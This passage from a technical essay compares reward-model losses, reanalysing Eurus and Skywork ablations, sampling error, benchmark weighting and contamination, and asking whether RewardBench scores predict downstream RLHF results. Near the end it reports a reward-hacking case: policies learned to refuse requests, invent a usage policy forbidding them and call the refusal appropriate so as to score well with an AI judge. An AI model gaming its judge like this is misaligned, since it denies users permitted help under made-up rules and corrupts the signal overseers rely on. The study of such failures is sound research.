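Cross-entropy was slightly worse than Bradley-Terry at picking correct solutions. The more common worry is that it damages chat ability, and the evidence on that conflicts. When Liu and colleagues at Skywork replaced Bradley-Terry with cross-entropy, their reward model lost 21 points on RewardBench's Chat split. When Yuan and colleagues removed the Bradley-Terry term from the Eurus loss, leaving only cross-entropy on the reasoning pairs, Chat accuracy stayed at about 97%.

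### The Eurus ablation

Yuan and colleagues retrained Eurus-RM-7B four times, each time leaving out part of the loss or part of the data. The full training data combines reasoning pairs from their UltraInteract dataset, general chat pairs from UltraFeedback, and safety pairs from UltraSafety.

| Version | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, both terms | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 82.4 |
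| Without the direct-reward term | 96.4 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| Without the Bradley-Terry term | 96.8 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| Without UltraSafety | 96.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 81.7 | 78.0 |
| UltraInteract only | 95.1 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 73.3 |

(The paper appears to swap the last two averages, printing 73.3 and then 78.0. The order here follows from the splits.)

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the direct-reward term improves reasoning, while Bradley-Terry helps with general chat. For the second claim they cite the Chat-Hard score, which falls from 65.3 to 58.5 without the Bradley-Terry term. But it falls almost as far, to 59.9, without the direct-reward term, so by the same argument that term would help with general chat too.

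The combination also gives the reasoning pairs more weight. When both answers in a pair score zero, each term contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.5 on each score, for a total of 1. The chat pairs have only the Bradley-Terry term, so the second term roughly doubles the reasoning pairs' early influence relative to chat. The paper doesn't include a run that doubles the Bradley-Terry term on the reasoning pairs, which would show whether the extra weight is enough to explain the gain.

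Chat-Hard is also an odd measure of general chat, because most of its pairs test whether a reward model gives a lower score to a polished answer that misses the instruction. The version trained only on UltraInteract, with no general chat pairs, scored 61.1, higher than either single-term version trained with 340,000 of those pairs.

AutoJ and MT-Bench are closer to ordinary chat. Both measure how often a reward model agrees with people's preferences between answers, and Yuan and colleagues tested every version of the reward model on them. The last two columns come from the first version of their paper (2024), and the others come from the ICLR version.

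| Version | AutoJ code | AutoJ maths | AutoJ other | AutoJ overall | MT-Bench | AutoJ overall (2024) | MT-Bench (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, both terms | 87.5 | 82.5 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 79.4 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| Without the direct-reward term | 83.8 | 82.5 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| Without the Bradley-Terry term | 88.8 | 92.5 | 79.4 | 81.9 | 79.6 | 65.6 | 72.6 |
| Without UltraSafety | 87.5 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 79.2 | 65.7 | 72.6 |
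| UltraInteract only | 73.8 | 80.0 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 58.7 | 67.2 |

In the ICLR version, the model without the Bradley-Terry term has the best score in all five columns, though most of the leads are tiny. Removing the term didn't lower the scores on these benchmarks, which it should have done if the term were important for general chat.

The overall Eurus scores rose by up to 16 points between the two versions of the paper, while the RewardBench results and the scores for GPT-4 and the other baselines stayed the same. In the 2024 version, all the Eurus percentages are consistent with a test of 120 pairs for code and 72 for mathematics. In the ICLR version, they are consistent with 80 and 40. The newer Eurus scores therefore seem to cover only some of the pairs, which makes the comparison with GPT-4 unreliable. Comparisons between Eurus models are safer, but a test of 40 pairs is very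 small. The ten-point lead in mathematics for the model trained without Bradley-Terry would be 37 right answers against 33.

### Sampling error

RewardBench's splits are larger, but still small enough for chance to matter. If a reward model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ pairs, the standard error of that score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the gap between two scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the same split, treating the two results as independent, it is

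$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With accuracies of 65.3% and 58.5% on Chat-Hard's 456 pairs, this gives 3.2 points.

| Comparison | Split | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus, both terms against no Bradley-Terry | Chat-Hard | 6.8 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Eurus, both terms against no direct reward | Chat-Hard | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Eurus, no direct reward against no Bradley-Terry | Chat-Hard | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
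| Eurus, no Bradley-Terry against both terms | Safety | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Eurus, both terms against no direct reward | Reasoning | 9.5 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Skywork, Bradley-Terry against cross-entropy | Chat | 20.9 | 2.5 | 8.3 |

The 1.4-point gap between the two single-term versions is noise. The 6.8-point fall, about 31 pairs, is borderline, and it is the largest fall among four splits. If removing Bradley-Terry had no real effect on any split, a gap this large would still appear on at least one of them about 13% of the time.

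However, the formula is probably too cautious, because both versions answered the same 456 pairs, and pairs on which they agree add nothing to the gap. If they disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, or 91, chance would typically produce a gap of about $\sqrt{91}$, or 9.5 pairs, and a gap of 31 pairs would be over three times that. Nobody can tell how often they disagreed without results for individual pairs.

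None of this accounts for variation between training runs, and Yuan and colleagues report only one run per version. Leaving out UltraSafety removed less than half a percent of the pairs, none of them about reasoning, yet the Reasoning score fell by 5.3 points. Much of that drop could be due to variation between runs.

Xie and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of the variation between runs. With five runs per loss, their Reasoning gain had a standard error of 2.1 points. If runs vary equally under both losses, the standard deviation on that split is about 3.3 points for single runs and about 4.7 for the gap between two single runs. Even the 9.5-point gain from the direct-reward term is only about twice the latter figure. Eurus-RM-7B is a larger model with far more training pairs, so its runs may vary less. Still, a 6.8-point change on Chat-Hard from one run per version is weak support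 for a claim about how Bradley-Terry affects chat ability.

### Which pairs lost the Bradley-Terry term

The ablation may not have removed Bradley-Terry from chat. The paper does not specify which loss the version "without Bradley-Terry" used for the 343,000 chat and safety pairs. This can't be checked in the code, because the developers released evaluation code but no training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Eurus* entry.

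There are three possibilities:

- The chat and safety pairs kept their Bradley-Terry loss.
- They switched to cross-entropy.
- They had no loss at all, so the model learned only from UltraInteract.

The version trained without Bradley-Terry almost certainly learned from the safety and chat pairs, though it is unclear how. It scored 83.8 on Safety and 81.9 on AutoJ, while the version trained on UltraInteract alone scored 63.7 and 72.8.

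An appendix to the ICLR paper also makes a switch to cross-entropy look unlikely. Yuan and colleagues trained reward models only on UltraFeedback, with one pair per prompt, to test their view that absolute rewards matter mainly for reasoning.

| Loss on chat pairs | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 94.5 | 44.1 | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| Bradley-Terry plus direct-reward term | 92.8 | 36.0 | 43.0 | 45.6 |

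The paper concludes that the term does not help on general chat, which understates the harm. Chat fell by only about six pairs, within the noise, but the other three splits fell by 8 to 11 points, or 2.5 to 5.4 standard errors. If fixed targets on chat pairs lower scores this much even when the Bradley-Terry loss is kept, a model trained on all its chat pairs with cross-entropy alone would be unlikely to lead on AutoJ.

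Yuan and colleagues most likely removed Bradley-Terry from the reasoning pairs and kept it on the chat pairs. If so, their experiment tests whether a reward model needs a pairwise loss on reasoning pairs to do well at chat, and it seems not to, except on Chat-Hard. The experiment cannot test whether chat pairs need Bradley-Terry, because about 43% of the training pairs still used it.

The most direct evidence on whether training for reasoning hurts chat comes from comparing the full model with the version without the direct-reward term. Adding the term to the reasoning pairs changed Chat, AutoJ and MT-Bench by at most 0.1 points and raised Chat-Hard by 5.4 points. In this study, a loss aimed at reasoning did not visibly reduce chat performance as long as it applied only to reasoning pairs.

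### Skywork's lost Chat pairs

Skywork's cross-entropy model got about 90 of the 358 Chat pairs wrong, compared with 15 under Bradley-Terry, a difference far too large to be sampling error. Skywork's result most likely differs from Eurus's because the two teams applied the loss to different data. Skywork applied cross-entropy to every pair, including chat. The Eurus appendix shows that fixed targets do harm on chat data even when added to Bradley-Terry, and Skywork's cross-entropy model had no pairwise term to limit the harm.

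The fixed-target explanation doesn't fit every detail. In the Eurus appendix, Chat barely moved and Chat-Hard fell by 8.1 points. At Skywork, Chat fell by 20.9 points and Chat-Hard by only 4.1. If fixed targets alone caused the drops, the two splits would probably fall in similar proportions. The experiments also differed in model size and chat data. Eurus used a 7B model and UltraFeedback, which contains ratings of general instructions. Skywork used a 27B model, and about three-quarters of its pairs are synthetic, with half of those being mathematics.

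A training problem is also possible. Liu and colleagues give a single learning rate, $10^{-6}$, for the 27B model, so they may have chosen it to suit Bradley-Terry. In Ahrabian and colleagues' study, Bradley-Terry trailed by about 20 points on Chat, probably because many runs failed. A drop that large on the easiest split can thus come from poor training as well as from an unsuitable loss. Another cross-entropy run, either at a different learning rate or on Skywork's reasoning pairs only, would help separate these explanations.

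### The effect of data against the effect of loss

Changing the training data can affect scores as much as changing the loss. The table shows how many points each split gained or lost when developers changed one of the two and tried to keep everything else the same. NormBT is Xie and colleagues' reweighted version of Bradley-Terry.

| Model | Change | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
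| Eurus 7B | Loss: remove the direct-reward term | −0.1 | −5.4 | −1.2 | −9.5 |
| Eurus 7B | Loss: remove the Bradley-Terry term | +0.3 | −6.8 | +3.1 | −2.8 |
| Eurus 7B | Data: remove UltraSafety | 0.0 | +0.9 | −13.0 | −5.3 |
| Eurus 7B | Data: remove UltraSafety and UltraFeedback | −1.4 | −4.2 | −17.0 | −13.6 |
| Gemma 27B | Loss: Bradley-Terry to cross-entropy | −20.9 | −4.1 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 27B | Data: 700,000-pair mixture to Skywork's 80,000 | −1.7 | +19.7 | +2.0 | +2.7 |
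| Gemma 2B | Loss: Bradley-Terry to NormBT | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 |
| Gemma 2B | Data: Unified-Feedback to Skywork | −14.0 | +33.0 | +4.5 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3B | Loss: Bradley-Terry to NormBT | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 |
| Llama 3B | Data: Unified-Feedback to Skywork | −9.5 | +28.4 | +8.2 | −4.7 |

For the 2B and 3B models, the NormBT rows use Unified-Feedback, and the rows with new data use plain Bradley-Terry. The new data changed Chat scores by 10 to 14 points and Chat-Hard scores by about 30, while the new loss changed them by less than 1.5. But on Reasoning, the new loss had the larger effect in both models. So the claim that data matter more than the loss holds in this study for chat but not for reasoning.

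The comparison is also somewhat biased against the loss. Switching datasets changes the prompts, answers, labels and often the number of examples, which is a much bigger change than applying a new formula to the same pairs.

Small edits to the data can also affect these scores. Liu and colleagues later removed about 5,000 Skywork pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench and retrained their models. The 27B model gained 2.0 points on Reasoning and lost 1.5 on Chat-Hard. None of their seven alternative losses had changed its Reasoning score by that much. They also started using a validation set to decide when to stop training, which may account for part of the difference. In a further experiment, they used several language models to filter the data to 66,000 pairs, and the 27B model's average rose from 93.8 to 96.3. They did not release this model, partly because they could not tell whether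 the higher score came from better rewards or from overfitting to the benchmark.

Gemma 2B judged about 50 fewer Chat pairs correctly after the switch to Skywork's data, but it may have stopped favoring longer answers rather than become worse at judging chat. The better answer is often the longer one in Chat and the shorter one in Chat-Hard, so a model that simply favored length would do well on Chat and worse than chance on Chat-Hard. The 2B model trained on Unified-Feedback fits this pattern, with 95.3 on Chat and 40.4 on Chat-Hard. Skywork's data include OffsetBias, which was built partly to counter the preference for longer answers, so training on it would be expected to lower the Chat score and raise the Chat-Hard score, as happened.

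Skywork's cross-entropy run doesn't show a tradeoff between reasoning and chat, since scores fell on both splits. The 3B model doesn't show one either, since its Reasoning and Chat scores both fell after training on the same mathematics-heavy data.

In the Eurus ablation, removing the chat and safety data lowered the score on RewardBench's Chat split by only 1.4 points, or about five pairs, but lowered AutoJ by 7.9 points and MT-Bench by 6.4. The drops were similar in the 2024 figures, at 5.8 points on AutoJ and 5.7 on MT-Bench. Neither change to the loss moved AutoJ or MT-Bench by more than 1.2 points in either set of figures. A developer who looked only at the Chat split would have concluded that a reward model could do without chat data.

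With UltraSafety already removed, removing UltraFeedback's 340,000 chat pairs also lowered the Reasoning score, from 81.7 to 73.4. This gives no sign that reasoning and chat compete for the model's capacity, because removing chat pairs should then have raised the score. Some of the drop may come from having fewer pairs in total.

### Chat ability in the language models

The same paper contains separate evidence about models that write answers. MT-Bench is used differently here, with a language model answering its questions and receiving a score out of ten. Yuan and colleagues ran it to check whether their training for reasoning had weakened other abilities.

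| Training | 7B model: MT-Bench | Llama-3 8B model: MT-Bench | Llama-3 8B model: average over the twelve tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pairs | 7.15 | 6.82 | 46.6 |
| DPO | 7.38 | 7.44 | 42.4 |
| KTO | 7.38 | 7.27 | 49.4 |
| NCA | 7.38 | 7.14 | 49.6 |

For the Llama-3 model, the methods' ranking on chat is the exact reverse of their ranking on the mainly reasoning tests. DPO, which uses the Bradley-Terry loss, had the best chat score and the worst average on the reasoning-heavy tests, while NCA did the reverse. This is the paper's clearest hint of a trade-off between losses, but the evidence is weak because the MT-Bench scores differ by at most 0.3 points out of ten and the three methods tied on the 7B model. All three also improved chat compared with the starting model, so none of them improved reasoning while weakening the model's existing chat ability.

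Changing the data had an effect of about the same size. With KTO, the Llama-3 model scored 7.5 on MT-Bench after training on UltraFeedback alone, 7.2 after UltraInteract alone and 7.3 after both. Its averages on the twelve tests were 48.8, 49.4 and 49.4, respectively. Adding chat pairs to the reasoning pairs recovered a little chat ability and did not change the average on the twelve tests.

Training for reasoning reduced chat ability much more at the earlier stage, when the models learned to imitate good answers. A 7B model trained only on UltraInteract solutions scored 17.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of an answer. Adding general chat examples to the training data raised the score to 44.0% and also improved results on code and mathematics. This stage used no preference loss, so training for reasoning can reduce general ability simply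 because the data leave out chat.

### Related results since Eurus

There seems to be no direct replication of the Eurus reward-model ablation. The closest relative is in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), which trains a reward model for mathematics from Qwen3-4B with the loss

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) + \lambda\,(r_c + r_r)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. That term is zero whenever the two scores are equally far from zero on opposite sides. For scores of 3 and 2 it pushes both down by $10\lambda$, and for 2.5 and −2.5 it does nothing. If the order is right, it therefore places the correct answer above zero and the wrong one below, as the direct-reward term does.

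But unlike the direct-reward term, it pushes both scores in the same direction by the same amount, so it does not directly widen the margin. Comparing the two losses could show whether the Eurus gain on reasoning came from fixing the level of the scores or from the extra push to widen the margin. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* supports its loss with a plot in which the scores of good and bad mathematical answers are well separated. The plot is weaker evidence than an accuracy comparison with plain Bradley-Terry on the same data, and it has no bearing on chat.

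Results from other fields are also mixed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* cites a 2026 study of speech quality in which pairwise training ordered recordings more accurately than regression on their scores, and a 2017 study of Atari games in which neither approach was consistently better.

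## How developers choose a loss, and what their tests can show

Developers usually train one reward model with each candidate loss and keep the loss with the highest RewardBench average. Liu and colleagues at Skywork did this with eight losses and kept Bradley-Terry, which averaged 93.8. The temperature-adjusted variant came second with 93.7, and getting one more Chat pair right would raise its average by about the difference. A lead this small can come from the way the benchmark weights its splits, or from ordinary variation between training runs. Even a clear lead matters only if reward models with higher scores produce better language models when used in training.

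### The effect of the weights

Lambert and colleagues weight RewardBench's four splits equally despite their different sizes, so one Chat pair counts about four times as much as a typical Reasoning pair.

Other weights are just as defensible. The table recalculates Skywork's results without Chat, and then with each split weighted by its number of pairs.

| Loss | Equal weights | Without Chat | Weighted by number of pairs | Reasoning only |
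|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 93.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 |
| Temperature-adjusted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 91.8 | 93.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin MSE | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 96.7 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 94.5 |

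Bradley-Terry ranks first when the four splits are weighted equally, but fourth without Chat and seventh on Reasoning alone. If the other three splits share the remaining weight equally, it beats the temperature variant only when Chat has more than about 21% of the total weight.

Bradley-Terry has the highest average without coming first on any split, because it does well on Chat and does not do badly anywhere else. That is an advantage for a general assistant but less of one for a mathematics tutor. A developer should fix each split's weight in the average before seeing any results, since some set of weights will favour almost any close contender.

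### Single runs and shared settings

Xie and colleagues trained five reward models with each of two losses, and the gain in the RewardBench average had a standard error of 0.61 points. If both losses vary equally, the average from a single run has a standard deviation of about 1 point. If eight equally good losses each got one run with that much variation, the best would beat the runner-up by about 0.6 points through luck alone. Bradley-Terry's lead at Skywork was 0.1 points. The seven losses other than cross-entropy spanned 1.5 points, where chance would typically produce a span of about 2.6. Skywork's 27B model probably varies less than the small models that Xie and colleagues trained, but this can't be checked with only one run per loss.

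Training settings can also bias the comparison. Skywork used a single learning rate, which may not have suited every loss, because the losses have different gradients with respect to the margin. When two answers have equal scores, the gradient of focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is about 60% as large as that of Bradley-Terry. When the model gives the chosen answer a 95% chance of winning, the focal gradient is less than 1% as large. AdamW, the optimiser that Skywork used, compensates for a constant difference in gradient size but not fully for one that changes during training.

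Xie and colleagues took more care, tuning the learning rate for the plain baseline and for the margin and label-smoothing variants. A well-tuned baseline makes NormBT's gain more convincing. The search has to use separate validation pairs, though, because choosing a learning rate by its RewardBench score would fit the reward model to the test.

The number of passes over the data matters too. Developers often stop after one pass to avoid overfitting, but Malik and colleagues found that eight of the eighteen best reward models in their experiments had trained for two. A loss that gives weak gradients could look poor after one pass but competitive after two.

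### Overlap with the test

Overlap between training and test prompts can also distort the scores. The script that Liu and colleagues used to clean Skywork's data looks for shared sequences of at least seven words or word fragments. It flagged 5,402 prompts there and 15,349 in the 700,000-pair mixture that served as a baseline. Removing the flagged pairs from the most affected source left 445 flagged prompts. The full results of retraining on the cleaned data were:

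| Model and data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, original | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| 27B, cleaned | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 |
| 8B, original | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| 8B, cleaned | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 93.1 |

Both models' average scores rose after the pairs were removed, though they should have fallen if the models had benefited from familiar prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. But Chat and Chat-Hard scores moved in opposite directions in the two models, so some of the change is probably noise.

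The improvement did not carry over to new prompts. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues scored the original 27B model at 75.8 and the retrained one at 75.3. Retraining lowered the mathematics score from 70.5 to 67.2, a difference of six of 183 items, even though it had raised the Reasoning score on the old benchmark by two points. Across many models, they also found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which suggests that some developers had fitted their models to the old benchmark.

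### Does a higher score produce a better language model?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes measuring accuracy on a fixed set of pairs as common practice, but treats how well that accuracy predicts the results of training as an open question. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one, then trained a copy of the Llama model on those pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, judged the resulting models without knowing which was which.

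The experiment collected 12,190 votes. The Arena scores are themselves Bradley-Terry strengths fitted to those votes. The table lists them alongside the RewardBench averages that Skywork listed for six of the nine reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench average | Arena score of the trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| Skywork 8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 92.2 | 1172 |
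| ArmoRM 8B | 90.8 | 1189 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 1173 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.4 | 1200 |
| No further training | – | 1178 |

Each Arena score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The reward model that led RewardBench produced no measurable improvement over the original Llama model, and the one with the lowest average of the six produced the largest improvement. The correlation between the two columns is −0.69, and Frick and colleagues also report a negative correlation for the models they tested. A lead of a point or two near the top of RewardBench is therefore a very weak guide to how much a reward model will improve the model trained with it. The result doesn't mean that a poor RewardBench score is a good sign, because all of these were strong reward models with similar averages.

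A language model trained with Athene-RM-70B had the highest Arena score, 1216, and would win about 55% of votes against the same model without that training. Four of the paper's authors had helped develop Athene, though the voting was blind. Two InternLM2 reward models from the same series finished 31 points apart, with the 7B model ahead of the 20B one, so something other than the loss must have mattered a good deal.

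Frick and colleagues built their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from 16,038 human votes and from answers whose correctness a program can check. Its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results. With only nine reward models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues examined many combinations of metric and category. A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs predicted the Arena results better than its accuracy in ranking whole chatbots. The two measures can differ widely. They report that on hard prompts, the ranking of 20 chatbots by Skywork's 27B model had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, but the model agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, compared with 59.8% for a baseline that judged answers by length.

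A reward model's scores in its weakest categories also predicted the Arena results better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. If a developer judged Skywork's eight losses by their lowest split score instead of their average, focal loss would rank first with 91.8 and Bradley-Terry fourth with 91.4.

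RewardBench 2 gives a more encouraging result for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select among 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. The models' average scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the average accuracy of the selected answers. However, the models varied widely in quality, and a benchmark that distinguishes good reward models from bad ones may not distinguish between two good ones.

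The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8B language model with PPO, a standard algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised the language model's average to about 60. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model, or when the two had trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models then gave little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe into their own pipeline instead of downloading the model. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to test a loss on the base model and prompts they intend to use.

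Testing the trained language model can also mislead developers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a large one, gpt-oss-120b. Judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the large judge only slightly better than judges that did not, but the difference was much larger when the judges were used in reinforcement learning. Language models trained with the non-reasoning judges soon earned high scores from those judges, while their scores from the large judge fell. Those trained with reasoning judges scored very well with the large judge, partly because they learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. An 8B model using this strategy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, where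 another language model is the judge.

### Reward variance

Even perfect accuracy does not guarantee fast learning. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its reward exceeds the average for the prompt, and the size of the push depends on the size of the excess. If a language model's usual answers all receive nearly the same reward, it learns slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ that the language model writes independently to prompt $x$, it equals

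$$\operatorname{Var} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right].$$

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $\operatorname{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\operatorname{Var}$ is the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's answers. Suppose one reward model scores a good answer 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, while another scores them 0.501 and 0.500. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second model's variance is 640,000 times smaller, which makes the lower bound on training time about 86 times as long.

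In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B language model and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, which correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of the language model's own answer pairs. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. Training with this model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the ordinary ones. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The model with squeezed scores, which the team designed to be accurate and slow, contributes to that negative correlation. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

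A reward model's accuracy matters more over longer training, because language models trained with inaccurate rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. It also matters more in best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Losses that change the scale of scores

Variance depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between losses. The optimal scores under temperature-adjusted Bradley-Terry with $T = 2$ are twice as large as under plain Bradley-Terry, so their variance is four times as large even though the ranking is the same. Hinge loss and InternLM2's penalty both limit the spread of scores.

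If a developer uses the raw scores, these differences change reinforcement learning even when accuracy is identical. The usual objective is the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Doubling every reward gives

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\text{KL} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\text{KL}\right),$$

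which has the same optimum as halving the penalty. A comparison that kept $\lambda$ fixed could credit a new loss with the effect of a looser penalty.

Razin and colleagues avoided this by putting all their reward models on a common scale. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, does something similar for each prompt by subtracting the mean reward of the sampled answers and dividing by their standard deviation. Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by the same positive factor then has no effect. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, but adding one would therefore bring no direct benefit here.

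The spacing between scores still matters. Under GRPO, scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while scores of 0, 1 and 10 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41. The order is the same, but training has no direct effect on the middle answer in the first case and discourages it in the second. Normalisation also magnifies trivial differences. Scores of 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02 produce the same result as 0, 1 and 2, so if all three answers are correct, the language model learns to favour one of them for no good reason. A loss that widens margins, like the Eurus combination, could therefore improve or harm reinforcement learning without changing accuracy. None of the Eurus, Skywork and NormBT comparisons of losses tests this.

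Some ranking errors can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified language model in which the score that determines an answer's probability grows at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 70% of the time, a partly correct one 29% and a fully correct one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.155, and the partly correct answer initially gains about twelve times as fast as the fully correct one. Training can then stall for a long time on mediocre answers. A reward model that mistakenly scored the partly correct answer 0 would steer the language model away from it and towards the correct one.

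Errors on answers that the language model almost never writes do little to help or harm training. This is a problem for any fixed benchmark, because its pairs come from other models. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that account for the harm of each error. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Chat and reasoning scores in 2026

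Two benchmarks that both have a reasoning category may measure different abilities. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on 1,097 items, each with four answers in different styles, such as terse and formal or long and casual. For each answer, they wrote a prompt that made it the most suitable of the four, such as a request for a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. They checked the mathematics and code answers for correctness, so only style makes one of those answers better than another.

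Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained with plain Bradley-Terry, was the best single-pass model.

| Test | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| Choosing among four answers | 56.1 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 53.4 | 49.2 |

A generative judge with 235 billion parameters had the highest average on the four-answer test, 49.3, compared with 25 for random guessing.

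Reasoning is the weakest category on RMGAP, but not because the reward model misses errors. It picks the one correct answer out of four on 77% of RewardBench 2's mathematics items. Zhou and Li suggest that differences in style are harder to detect in derivations and code because there is less room for them. A loss that helped a reward model find mistakes might therefore not improve its RMGAP Reasoning score. Language models wrote all of RMGAP's prompts and answers, and Zhou and Li did not test whether a high score leads to better results after training.

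### A comparison that could settle the choice

A decisive test would start from one base model and one set of pairs, with checked labels for reasoning and human preferences for chat. It would compare at least four losses:

- plain Bradley-Terry on every pair;
- Bradley-Terry with double weight on the reasoning pairs, the control missing from the Eurus study;
- Bradley-Terry with the direct-reward term on the reasoning pairs;
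- NormBT.

Developers should give each loss the same budget for tuning its learning rate and number of passes, using validation pairs that are not in the final test.

Each loss also needs several runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about $15.7\,(s/d)^2$ runs per loss, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. Xie and colleagues' results imply that $s$ is about 3.3 points on Reasoning for small models. Detecting a five-point gain would then take about seven runs per loss, and detecting a two-point gain would take more than 40. Larger models may need fewer. Publishing the result for every test pair would also make the comparison more precise.

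The test prompts should be new, and the answers should come from the language model the developer plans to train. Best-of-N on problems with known solutions would measure how well each reward model picks correct answers. The developer would then run reinforcement learning on a language model from the same family as the reward model, normalising scores in the same way for every loss. A program can grade the mathematics and code, but people should judge the chat because a trained model can easily fool a language-model judge. Detecting a 55% win rate in a direct comparison takes about 780 votes, four times as many as Frick and colleagues collected for a typical pair of models.

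The computing time is manageable for small models. Five reinforcement-learning runs for each of the four losses would take about 60 hours on eight GPUs, at Yin and colleagues' rate of about three hours per run.
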